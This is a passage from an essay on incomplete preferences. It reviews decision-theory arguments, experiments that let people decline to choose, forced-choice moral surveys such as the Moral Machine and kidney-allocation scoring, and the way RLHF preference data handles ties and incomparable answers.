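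Repeating the choice also makes the dollar look more attractive. If a person with no preference between tea and coffee played 10,000 rounds with vouchers for the two drinks in the boxes, always taking the box with the dollar would bring in $10,000 more than always taking the other box. The number of vouchers for each drink would usually differ by less than 200 between the two policies. Almost anyone would prefer the money. Schoenfield could agree, because a better result is nearly certain over many rounds, and still maintain that someone who chooses only once may take either box.

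### From outcomes to lotteries

Lederman accepts the argument from the odds for preferring the left-hand box, but questions what the multi-utility theory implies about other gambles. The left-hand box stochastically dominates the right-hand one, which means we can match each share of probability in the left-hand box with an equal share in the right-hand box so that the left-hand outcome is always at least as good and sometimes better. Here, law and a dollar is matched with law, and music and a dollar with music. Lederman keeps the principle that people should prefer dominant lotteries, and so rejects comparing the boxes separately for each way the coin could have landed.

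Lederman proposes replacing it with a weaker principle called Negative Dominance. A person should prefer lottery L to lottery M only if she prefers at least one possible outcome of L to at least one possible outcome of M. This allows Nora to prefer the left-hand box because she prefers law and a dollar to law alone, even though those two outcomes never occur together.

But Negative Dominance rules out Nora's preference for a coin toss between law and music over teaching, since she prefers neither career to teaching.

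The culprit is the independence axiom. Lederman illustrates the conflict with a consumer who likes apples and oranges but has no preference about gaining four of one fruit in exchange for two of the other. Suppose that she finds an equal chance of gaining or losing some number of apples exactly as good as no change, and likewise for oranges. More generally, she values any gamble over one fruit at its average, if the amount of the other fruit is fixed. The argument then goes as follows:

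1. By independence, a gamble with equal chances of gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges is exactly as good as no change.
2. Add four oranges to the outcome in which she loses apples, and four apples to the outcome in which she loses oranges. By independence, the gamble is now better than no change.
3. In two of the four outcomes, she now gains four oranges and either keeps her apples or loses four of them. An equal chance of these is as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two outcomes are together as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
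4. By independence again, she prefers a coin toss between those two trades to no change, even though she prefers neither trade to no change.

Her preference for the coin toss violates Negative Dominance. Lederman proves similar results with weaker assumptions that allow for people who dislike risk or who care less about each extra apple. So someone whose preferences have gaps of this kind must generally give up either independence or Negative Dominance.

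The multi-utility theory keeps independence. Lederman explores giving it up, and proves that Negative Dominance is consistent with preferring dominant lotteries and with valuing a gamble at its average whenever all its outcomes are comparable with one another. But without independence, a mixture of two gambles may not be as good as no change even when each gamble is. Lederman acknowledges that this needs a new kind of justification, because people usually reject independence out of a concern for security, which doesn't seem to explain this case. Someone who finds both independence and Negative Dominance compelling could instead conclude that incomplete preferences are irrational.

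The case for taking the dollar in Hare's two-box example needs only the principle about dominant lotteries, which is weaker than independence. Nora could therefore consistently take the dollar and still have no preference between teaching and the coin toss. Her ranking of careers doesn't determine her ranking of gambles, so an interviewer who wants to know whether she would give up teaching for an equal chance of law or music has to ask her.

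## Experiments that let people decline to choose

If an interviewer asks Nora whether she would give up teaching for an equal chance of law or music, she can say that she has no preference. Economists tend to distrust such statements when nothing is at stake, and would rather watch people choose with money or goods at stake. But if Nora takes law over music, she may prefer it, be indifferent, or have no ranking and have picked law only because she had to choose. Paying her according to her choice doesn't distinguish these cases, since she could still take law in any of them.

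Experimenters have tried to get around this problem by looking for patterns across many choices, or by letting people decline to choose and seeing who does.

### Patterns across several menus

The test proposed by Eliaz and Ok compares what someone takes from different menus, and works best if she can name every option she would be happy with. Nora prefers improved law to ordinary law but can't rank either of them against music, so she might answer like this:

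| Menu | What she would be happy to take |
|---|---|
| Law, music | Either |
| Improved law, law | Improved law |
| Improved law, music | Either |
| Improved law, law, music | Improved law or music |

The small-improvement test rules out indifference between law and music, even though Nora takes both from the first menu. She would still take music when improved law is available. On Eliaz and Ok's theory, someone who is indifferent between two options takes both or leaves both whenever they appear together, but Nora takes music and leaves law in the last menu.

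Her answers break the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual standard of consistency in economics. Under this axiom, if she is willing to take law when music is available, she should never be willing to take music but not law when both are available. Most analysts would therefore call her inconsistent, although she has followed the same preferences throughout. Eliaz and Ok replace the axiom with a weaker one that allows for choices like hers.

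The test can rule out indifference but can't confirm it. As *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021) points out, any choices that fit a person with some ties and some gaps also fit a person with gaps in place of all the ties. Eliaz and Ok avoid this ambiguity by assuming that whenever someone can't compare two options, she ranks some third option against one of them but not the other, as Nora does with improved law. But *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this assumption places no further restriction on choices, so nobody could check it from choices alone.

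People usually pick one option instead of listing all the acceptable ones, and may pick a different one next time. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022) extend the approach to this variation in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation and stochastic choice*. They give methods for telling when the variation could come from indifference, indecisiveness, or a willingness to occasionally try something other than the best option.

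Another test lets people postpone the choice. Suppose Nora chooses only when some option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise waits. If she were indifferent between law and music, she would take either, so if she waits, she can't compare them. This test distinguishes indifference from incomparability without Eliaz and Ok's extra assumption, but only if people have no other reason to wait.

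### Paying to postpone

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) retells a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop, found two attractive encyclopaedias and left with neither. He would happily have bought either one if it had been the only one in the shop.

Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, tested for this kind of hesitation with lotteries. Participants could commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both open and choose a week later. Committing added a small bonus to the prizes, so waiting cost money. Someone who preferred either option should have committed to it and collected the bonus, and someone who was indifferent should have committed to either. Some participants chose to wait, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". They also found that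 people were still generally averse to risk when the analysis allowed for incomplete preferences.

Their conclusion depends on a link between being unable to compare two options and wanting to keep both open. But a person with complete preferences might also pay to wait if she expected to learn something during the week or thought her tastes might change.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments with real goods at the University of St Andrews. They selected five headsets with similar prices but different strengths (one, for example, was wireless but from a little-known brand) and showed participants all 26 menus of two to five headsets. Of the 282 people in the analysis, 128 had to pick a headset from every menu, and 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now" instead. At the end, each person chose again from one randomly drawn menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners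 who had postponed at that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, while those who changed their minds lost £4 or £6.

About a third of those who could postpone did so at least once, and this group postponed at nearly half of the menus. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about indecisiveness, which measured agreement with statements such as "I delay deciding".

In the first experiment, participants knew they could try on the headsets before their final choice, so they might have postponed to learn more. The second experiment removed this opportunity, and people postponed about as often. A more serious problem is that the first experiment included menus with only one headset, and 58 people postponed even when they had nothing to compare. The researchers excluded these people, which left 86 in that group. The main findings on consistency hold with or without the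 exclusion, but the postponements on one-headset menus show that many people will postpone for reasons unrelated to incomplete preferences.

### Choosing several options at once

The designs above show who hesitates, but they don't let people say that two options are equally good. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2026) let participants select as many options as they liked from each menu. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, an earlier draft of the same study, describes the experiment in detail.

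The options were six pairs of £10 gift cards for supermarkets, coffee shops, a bookshop and restaurants, all usable in the local town. Each person saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs. The forced group had to select at least one pair from every menu, while the free group could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Each group had 141 members. Across both groups, nine people gave uninformative answers, always postponing or always selecting everything.

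At the end, the computer drew one menu for each person, and the reward depended on the earlier answer:

- Someone who had selected some of the pairs now chose one to keep. She received her full cash payment if it was among those she had selected, and less if it was not.
- Someone who had selected every pair received one of them at random, along with the full cash payment.
- Someone who had postponed now had to choose, and lost a small part of the cash.

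A person with complete preferences therefore has a reason to select only her favourites. If she selects all the pairs, she may get one she likes less, so she should select them all only when she likes them equally. Someone who can't compare the pairs might select all of them or pay to wait.

The draft compares each person's 50 decisions with three models. In the first, she has complete preferences and selects the best pairs. In the second, her preferences are incomplete and she selects every pair that nothing else on the menu beats. In the third, her preferences are also incomplete, but she selects a pair only if it is at least as good as everything else, and otherwise postpones. A computer searched every possible set of preferences over the six pairs for the one that required the fewest changes to her decisions. The draft counts a model as a good explanation if it required at most 10 changes,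 and breaks ties in favour of complete preferences. In simulations, random answers never required fewer than 18 changes.

| Best explanation | Forced group (138 people) | Free group (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete preferences | 46% | 24% |
| Incomplete, selects whatever nothing beats | 9% | 5% |
| Incomplete, postpones if no pair is at least as good as the rest | – | 28% |
| None of the three | 45% | 42% |

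In the 2026 version, the models explain around 55% of all participants well. Complete preferences are the best explanation for 33% and incomplete preferences for 22%.

The difference between the two groups may be more informative than these totals. Incomplete preferences best explain the choices of 9% of the forced group and 33% of the free group, although both groups came from the same pool of participants and the three models together explain about as many people in each. The most likely reason is that many people who would appear to have complete preferences when forced to choose turn out to have incomplete ones when they can postpone. The model with postponement also doesn't fit just anyone. Of the 38 people for whom it was the best model, 37 fitted it better than almost all simulated people who postponed at the same menus and otherwise answered at random.

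Of the 57 people with incomplete preferences, 36 showed both ties and gaps. Most of these distinctions came from postponement, and only six from Eliaz and Ok's test.

These shares depend on the limit the analyst sets. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, analysed only the forced group, with a looser limit of 15 changes, and found that complete preferences explained the choices of 72% of its members well. That analysis didn't test any model of incomplete preferences, so such a model might fit some of these people better.

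### Asking for a coin toss

Another way to decline is to have the choice made at random. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, offered people a €15 prize for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in known proportions, and the other held 100 in proportions a colleague had chosen in secret. Participants answered 21 questions, in which the known urn ranged from all red to all black in steps of five balls. In each question they could pick an urn or leave the choice to a fair random device, and one question counted for real money.

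According to the standard theories, a person should use the random device at most once, because if the unknown urn is exactly as good as a 45% chance of winning, a 50% chance is better. About half of the participants used the device repeatedly, just as Martha had no preference over a range of risks. They did this even though the option was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which could be true for only one question.

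Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people used the random device repeatedly. When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, people hardly ever used the device more than once, but when they raised the prize on the unknown urn instead, many people still used it repeatedly. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), also rules out the possibility that people treated different chances of winning as the same.

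Hedging is a harder objection to answer. Someone who dislikes unknown odds might want a coin toss because it makes her less dependent on the unknown urn, even if her preferences are complete. In a follow-up experiment, participants therefore had to pay a small fee for the toss, on the reasoning that anyone who preferred it would pay. Costa-Gomes and colleagues report that half of the repeated users never paid and about a third always did. Cettolin and Riedl took never paying as evidence of incomplete preferences and always paying as evidence of a liking for randomisation. If repeated users were again about half of the participants, those who never paid were only about a quarter of the total.

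In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) devised a test that can rule out hedging. Participants looked at two shapes and could bet on either one being larger. They also compared each bet with a lottery for the same prize, and gave the range of the lottery's winning chances over which they wanted a coin toss to decide between the two.

Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets. When the lottery has a 54% chance of winning, she would rather toss a coin between the left-hand bet and the lottery than take the lottery, and likewise for the right-hand bet. If she has complete preferences and likes to hedge, she should like an equal mixture of these two coin tosses at least as much as the lottery. Half of that mixture is the lottery, which wins 54% of the time. The other half is an even split between the left and right bets, which wins 50% of the time whichever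 shape is larger. The mixture therefore wins 52% of the time, and nobody who wants the prize should choose it over the lottery.

Many choices in the experiment fitted the standard theory. Almost all the others also conflicted with the common theories of hedging, and often with a much broader class of complete preferences. Since everyone would rather bet on the larger shape, these gaps in their preferences concern what they believe, and don't show that anyone has values she can't weigh against each other.

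### Answering "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 online participants directly how they ranked pairs of gambles. The payments depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day, three days later, would be a verb. For example, one gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know". They answered 50 of these questions, and another 50 about the same gambles in which they had to choose one.

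To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their rankings, ignoring any question they answered with "I don't know", and then choose between two other gambles for them. Each person had a 10% chance of a bonus, which averaged $12.10.

Thirty-nine percent of participants answered "I don't know" at least once, but these answers made up only about 3% of comparisons. Those participants gave the answer an average of 3.3 times in 50 comparisons, and nobody gave it more than 17 times. Participants distinguished "I don't know" from "equal". When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% ranked the two equally and fewer than 1% answered "I don't know". The pairs of gambles they couldn't compare also differed more in their payments than the pairs they ranked equally.

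Uncertainty about the odds explained little of this. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still gave at least one "I don't know". When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% did. In the urn experiment, by contrast, repeated hesitation almost vanished once people knew the odds, although every question there compared a chance of one fixed prize with one fixed payment.

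Halevy and colleagues object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee that people do best by answering honestly, and that someone who wanted a coin toss couldn't answer in a way that made the algorithm give her one. Nielsen and Rigotti reply with evidence that people answered honestly anyway. When participants reported a strict preference between two gambles, it matched their forced choice between the same gambles 86% of the time. One version of the algorithm also ranked the pairs that people had left unranked. It used their other answers to estimate a single figure for each person's aversion to risk, which ranks every pair of gambles. Another version didn't do this, and people answered in much the same way.

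In the remaining 14% of cases, the forced choice contradicted the strict preference. If each such reversal reveals a gap that the person hadn't noticed, 98% of participants had incomplete preferences. Reversals were most common on the questions that others most often answered with "I don't know", which supports this reading. But people with complete preferences would also make more mistakes on difficult questions, so 98% is better treated as an upper limit.

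The lower figure may also depend on how simple the gambles were. In another treatment with 200 people, Nielsen and Rigotti hid some payments or wrote them as awkward sums, and 76% answered "I don't know" at least once. Careers and moral dilemmas are harder to compare than small gambles, so gaps in people's preferences may be more common there.

### Whether forced answers are less consistent

In 1957, Luce and Raiffa suggested that "intransitivities often occur when a subject forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". Later experiments support this suggestion, though the effect is smaller than it first appears.

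| Experiment | Measure | Forced | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headsets | People with fully consistent choices | 57% | 71% |
| Gift cards | People with fully consistent choices | 4% | 13% |
| Word-of-the-day gambles | Choices that violate transitivity | 4.0% | 1.7% |

People who postpone make fewer choices, and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of simulated people who were consistent when choosing at random from the same menus. After this correction the scores were 57% and 61%, so the gap shrank from 14 percentage points to about four. Their smaller experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference between the groups.

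The gambles have a similar complication. The 1.7% counts only violations among strict preferences, and including violations that involve ties raises it to 3.3%. Only 29% of the violations under forced choice involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or been unable to rank, so most of the inconsistency came from pairs on which people had reported a definite preference.

The effect was much larger for indecisive people. Among the third of headset participants with the highest indecisiveness scores, 47% of the forced group were fully consistent, compared with 78% of the free group. Among the least indecisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. An average over everyone therefore understates the effect on the people most likely to have gaps in their preferences.

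### Other reasons to decline

Some people may decline because choosing takes effort. In the second headset experiment, postponing at a menu cost 50p only if the computer drew that menu and the person won. The expected cost was therefore about half a penny, so even a slight reluctance to think might have been enough to make people postpone. But people don't seem to have postponed to save time. Gift-card participants had to stay for 50 minutes however fast they answered, and they took about 6 seconds to postpone at menus with two pairs and 13 seconds at menus with four. They also postponed less often at larger menus, where comparing all the options would have taken more work. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, "I don't know" was the slowest answer on average, although the difference from a strict preference was not quite statistically significant.

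People may instead have a preference but be unsure what it is. They then have a reason to postpone, since a headset participant could pay 50p to avoid a £6 charge for changing her mind. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that the group forced to choose became more consistent during the experiment, perhaps because people were working out what they liked. If so, some gaps in preferences are temporary, but a forced answer early in the session would still be a poor guide to what the person later decided she wanted.

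When declining to choose leads to a coin toss, people may decline because they like randomising, which is the most serious rival explanation to incomplete preferences. Agranov and Ortoleva, in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, say studies consistently find that people often answer differently when they face the same choice many times. Costa-Gomes and colleagues note that some will even pay to have a choice made at random. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to test why people mix their choices, and found that random variation in choice explained most cases and incomplete preferences only a small share. These findings weaken any estimate of incompleteness based on coin tosses alone. They matter less for Nielsen and Rigotti's 39%, because answering "I don't know" in their experiment brought neither a coin toss nor a chance to decide later.

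## Forced moral choices: the Moral Machine and kidney allocation

The people in those experiments chose headsets, gift cards or small gambles for themselves. Researchers in AI ethics have asked much higher-stakes questions, such as which of two strangers should live, and turned the answers into rules a machine could follow. Most of their surveys allow only "A" or "B" as an answer.

### The Moral Machine

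The Moral Machine is a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If the car stays on course, it will kill one group of characters, and if it swerves, it will kill another. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. They can't answer that the outcomes are equally bad or that they are unable to decide. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

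Each group has between one and five members, who may include children, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. The dilemmas differ in nine factors, such as the number of characters, their age, sex and social status, and whether they are crossing the road legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone would have seen the same one twice, and the data can't show whether people would have repeated their answers.

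For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often people spared one kind of character than the other. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The difference for age was 49 percentage points, equivalent to sparing the young in about three-quarters of the dilemmas that set them against the old. People showed weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. Participants chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries.

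These averages can't reveal indecision. For example, the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak, which could mean that people disagreed with one another, that they thought the factor irrelevant, or that many couldn't decide and clicked at random.

### From answers to a voting rule

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18.25 million of these comparisons, from 1.3 million people, to build a rule for automated decisions. It has four steps:

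1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each person. The model describes an outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many children it involves, and gives each number a weight. The weighted sum is the outcome's utility, and the chance that the person chooses one outcome over another depends on the difference between their utilities.
3. Average everyone's weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, choose the outcome with the highest utility on the averaged weights.

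Noothigattu and colleagues intended the rule only for dilemmas that the car cannot avoid and the law does not settle. They proved that many common voting rules would accept the same outcome if people's preferences followed the averaged model. They also compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models, and the two methods produced the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes.

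That comparison tests the averaging but not whether the individual models are right. Each person answered only about 14 questions, fewer than the number of weights in the model, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Awad had described the original experiment as purely descriptive, although he and others then proposed using its data to automate decisions.

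The last step can turn a very slight average preference into a fixed policy. Suppose 999 people give age no weight and one person slightly favours the young. The average weight then favours the young, so the car would spare them in every dilemma where the groups differed only in age. This would be reasonable if the 999 were content to let someone else decide, but they might think a car should never take age into account.

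### Letting people choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the Moral Machine found preferences for unequal treatment because participants could not ask for equality. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how to program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each factor. About half had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The others could also answer that cars should treat men's and women's lives equally.

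When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% of respondents saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option. About 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

A second study, with 843 Americans, reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the characteristic in question. Most people still chose this option for sex (92.6%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that ignored personal characteristics to one that used them.

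In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers object to the wording of the first study. The word "kill" appeared in the two unequal options but not in the equal one, which could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". In the second study, less attractive wording reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The researchers also note that Moral Machine visitors who thought age was irrelevant could have ignored it when choosing. If millions had done so, the data would have shown no preference about age.

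After 13 dilemmas, Moral Machine visitors could also set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people adjusted at least one. The midpoint was the most common position for sex and fitness, in line with Bigman and Gray's results, but not for age, where people still favoured the young. Social status was the only factor on which the slider settings clearly contradicted the choices in the dilemmas, since people had favoured high-status characters when forced to choose but asked for equality on the slider.

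The sliders avoid the problem with the word "kill", but they usually started at positions estimated from the visitor's earlier forced choices. These starting positions may have shifted the final answers towards them, as opening questions can in the time trade-off. The pattern was similar among people who moved the slider in question, but they had seen its starting position too. So it remains unclear how many people want cars to ignore age.

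### Whether equal treatment means indifference

If people who chose equal treatment were indifferent between saving a man and saving a woman, a small advantage on either side should have decided whom to save. But most people also chose to ignore fitness and social status, so making the man slightly fitter would not have given him priority. People did still compare some outcomes, since the most common answer when the groups differed in size was to save the larger one.

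A principle of equality explains these answers better. Most people seem to think that a car should not use personal characteristics to decide who dies. This is a preference about how to program cars, and it can belong to a complete ranking. Someone who ranks equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men third would honestly choose to save women when forced to pick a sex, and would just as honestly choose equal treatment when that option is available.

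Bigman and Gray's results therefore show that a forced choice can leave out the option people like best, but they don't show that people's preferences are incomplete. Some participants may have chosen equal treatment because they could not compare the lives at stake, or because they objected to comparing them, as Anderson's respondent would object to pricing a friendship. The studies didn't ask for reasons, so these participants' answers would look the same as those of participants who held a principle of equality.

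### Scoring kidney patients

Kidney exchanges help patients whose willing donor has an incompatible kidney. Two patients can sometimes swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the combination of swaps that allows the most transplants. When several combinations tie, the choice between them depends on details of the software. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) proposed using people's moral judgements to break such ties.

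They invented eight patients, who were either 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Each of 289 participants chose who should get a kidney in all 28 possible pairs, with no way to call two patients equal. Freedman and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the pooled answers. These are five of the eight scores:

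| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, drank rarely, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, drank rarely, skin cancer | 0.236 |
| 30, drank heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, drank rarely, healthy | 0.070 |
| 70, drank heavily, skin cancer | 0.003 |

The scores predict what share of people would choose each patient in a pair. For instance, they predict that about 60% would choose the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over the healthy 70-year-old who drank rarely.

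The revised algorithm still finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the combination of that size whose patients have the highest total score. In simulations of five years of matching, it matched about the same share of patients as the standard algorithm. But it matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones, while the standard algorithm matched all eight types at about the same rate. The change most affected patients with hard-to-match blood types.

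Noothigattu and colleagues object that these scores measure how often people choose a patient, not how much more valuable it is to save that patient. If 90% of people would save a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues had a similar worry, so they replaced the scores with numbers from 1 to 0.993 that kept the same order. The change made very little difference to who got a kidney.

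The test largely resolves the objection, but it shows that the algorithm uses little more than the ranking. A patient type gets almost the same advantage over another whether it ranks just above or far above it. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes that an algorithm of this kind will always save the preferred type of patient. Freedman and colleagues present their scores as a proof of concept and advise against using them in a real exchange.

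### Letting people ask for a coin toss

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues gave each participant 15 choices between kidney patients. One group of 60 had to pick a patient. Another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and did so in 275 of their 930 answers, or about 30%.

An analyst might discard the coin answers or count each as half a vote for either patient. Neither method reproduces the forced group's results.

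| Group and treatment of coin answers | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced group | 83% |
| Coin group, coin answers discarded | 89% |
| Coin group, coin answers split equally | 77% |

Discarding the coin answers makes people look more united than the group that had to pick a patient, while splitting them evenly between the two patients makes people look less united. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted a coin toss would have picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when forced. So they were not generally indifferent, and many probably leaned towards one patient but still preferred to leave the decision to chance.

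In a larger experiment, 132 people each judged 40 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. Of these people, 106 asked for a coin toss at least once. For each of the 106, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several models to half of that person's answers and tested the models on the other half.

| When the model predicts a coin toss | People it fitted best |
|---|---|
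| The patients have nearly equal utility | 29 |
| Both patients have high utility | 22 |
| One patient has much higher utility | 11 |
| Both patients have low utility | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every attribute | 0 |

Three comparison models were best for the other 36 people. One of these, a small neural network, was best for 30 of them, but it predicted the typical participant's new answers slightly worse than random guessing. The usual assumption that people are undecided only when options are nearly equal therefore fits some people but not most. The differences between the main models were often small, and 20 answers per person is a small sample, so the counts are only a rough guide to why any individual hesitated.

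Only the last model in the table resembles the gardener's partial order, and it was not the best model for anyone. This is some evidence against the simplest account of incomplete preferences, but not against every account. The model uses only the attribute on which a patient compares worst, however large the patient's other advantages are. With Nora's two utility functions, large advantages can outweigh small disadvantages, and McElfresh and colleagues didn't test such a model.

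The other four models assume that each person has a single utility function and chooses a coin toss for some further reason, so they can predict indecision even when a person's ranking has no gaps. The small-improvement test could help check this assumption if it also asked people to choose between the original and improved versions of the same patient. Someone who can't detect such small differences should want a coin toss there too, while someone with incomplete preferences should choose the improved version.

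The wording of the third answer is another difficulty. People may ask for a coin toss because they can't compare the patients, because they think a lottery is fair, or because they don't want to be responsible for a death. McElfresh and colleagues mention research in which people said they did not want to "play god". Someone with a complete ranking of the patients could feel the same reluctance.

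### Asking the same question again

If people have no settled preference between two patients, they may give different answers on different days. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of their two studies analysed responses from 52 people, who saw six of the pairs twice in every session. The order of the patients and their attributes varied.

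Almost everyone agreed on three of the pairs, and people gave their own usual answer to these more than 99% of the time on average. Participants disagreed on the other three, and gave their usual answer only 86% to 88% of the time. Only five people answered all six pairs the same way every time. The changes were probably not accidental, because the survey asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they gave an answer that wasn't their usual one.

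Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the person's choices across 5.76 million possible pairs. With their simpler type of model, models fitted to two sessions from the same person agreed on 83% of pairs on average, compared with 78% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model learns from so few answers, but models of a simulated person who always followed the same rule agreed on 89%. A single survey can therefore be a misleading guide to the same person's later choices.

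People changed their answers more often when the two patients' fitted scores were close, which suggests that many changes came from random variation in close decisions. But Boerstler and colleagues fitted the scores partly to the same repeated answers, and someone who keeps switching between two patients will tend to get similar scores for them. The connection may therefore be weaker than it appears. Participants also could not say that they were undecided, so we can't tell from the study whether a decision was close or the person had no preference.

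### Rules of thumb

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier interviews by Keswani and others, in which people explained how they would allocate a kidney. Some interviewees cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Others counted the attributes in each patient's favour and chose the patient with more. One interviewee worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might have different priorities.

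Counting attributes can produce the same pattern of answers as incommensurable values. Suppose patient A is younger and has more dependants, while patient B drank less and has waited longer. Each has two advantages, so a person who decides by counting them will be undecided. Making A a year younger doesn't change the count, so she will still be undecided between A and B. But she will prefer the younger version of A to the original, because it has one advantage and no disadvantages. Her answers pass the small-improvement test, but she might be using a shortcut that she would abandon if she had more time.

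Cousins and colleagues therefore built models that first simplify each attribute, for example by treating any number of dependants above zero as the same, and then combine the results. The 2026 version of the paper reports that these models are at least as accurate as earlier ones on kidney decisions. They may describe people's reasoning better, but they still cannot represent an undecided answer, because the probabilities of choosing the two patients must add up to 1.

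### What the allocation rule does with an undecided case

Suppose a respondent can't decide between the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily and the healthy 70-year-old who drank rarely. Freedman and colleagues' survey would make her choose, and the model would treat her choice like any other. If the survey had an "undecided" box but the analyst discarded her answer, the scores would still rank the two patients, as they did law and philosophy. Counting her answer as half a vote for each patient would not guarantee a tie, even if everyone else was also undecided, because the scores also depend on how each patient did against the other six.

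When a tie in the exchange comes down to these two patients, the algorithm gives the kidney to the one with the higher published score. That is always the 30-year-old, although the scores predict that about 40% of people would choose the 70-year-old.

A defender of the algorithm could reply that someone has to get the kidney, and that the standard software's arbitrary choice reflects people's views no better. This is a good reply if there is only one kidney to allocate, but over many allocations a fixed ranking repeatedly disadvantages the same kinds of patients, including in cases where respondents had no preference. A lottery would give both patients a chance, and McElfresh and colleagues' participants asked for one in 30% of their answers. An exchange could use scores for the clear cases and a lottery for the rest, but only if its survey had recorded which cases left people undecided.

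## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

Freedman and colleagues had only eight types of kidney patient to score. A language model can write any number of answers, so its developers use a reward model to score answers that nobody has compared. They then train the language model further so that its answers score highly. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

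### From the labeller's screen to the training data

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) compares two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One bluntly tells them to practise, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other is warmer, calls the panic normal and suggests one quick practice run before resting. Suppose a labeller, Rosa, has to choose the better reply. She thinks the warm one would calm the person down and the blunt one would get them to bed sooner, but she cannot weigh these advantages against each other.

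An early version of RLHF let people in Rosa's position say that they couldn't compare two options. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short video clips of their behaviour. People could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. An "equal" answer counted as half a vote for each clip. The researchers left the pairs that people couldn't compare out of the training data, so the reward model never learned which pairs these were and still scored the clips in them.

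Later datasets usually give annotators fewer choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, note that human preference datasets rarely include even an "indifferent" option, because it seems to carry no useful information. They define indifference as preferring neither response, which covers both an exact tie and Rosa's inability to compare.

Analysts often drop ties when people are allowed to declare them. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for closely matched pairs, in which the winner took no more than 60% of the decisive votes. We would expect this rise if most ties mean rough equality, but it could also occur if closely matched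 models have different strengths and produce many pairs of answers that people can't compare.

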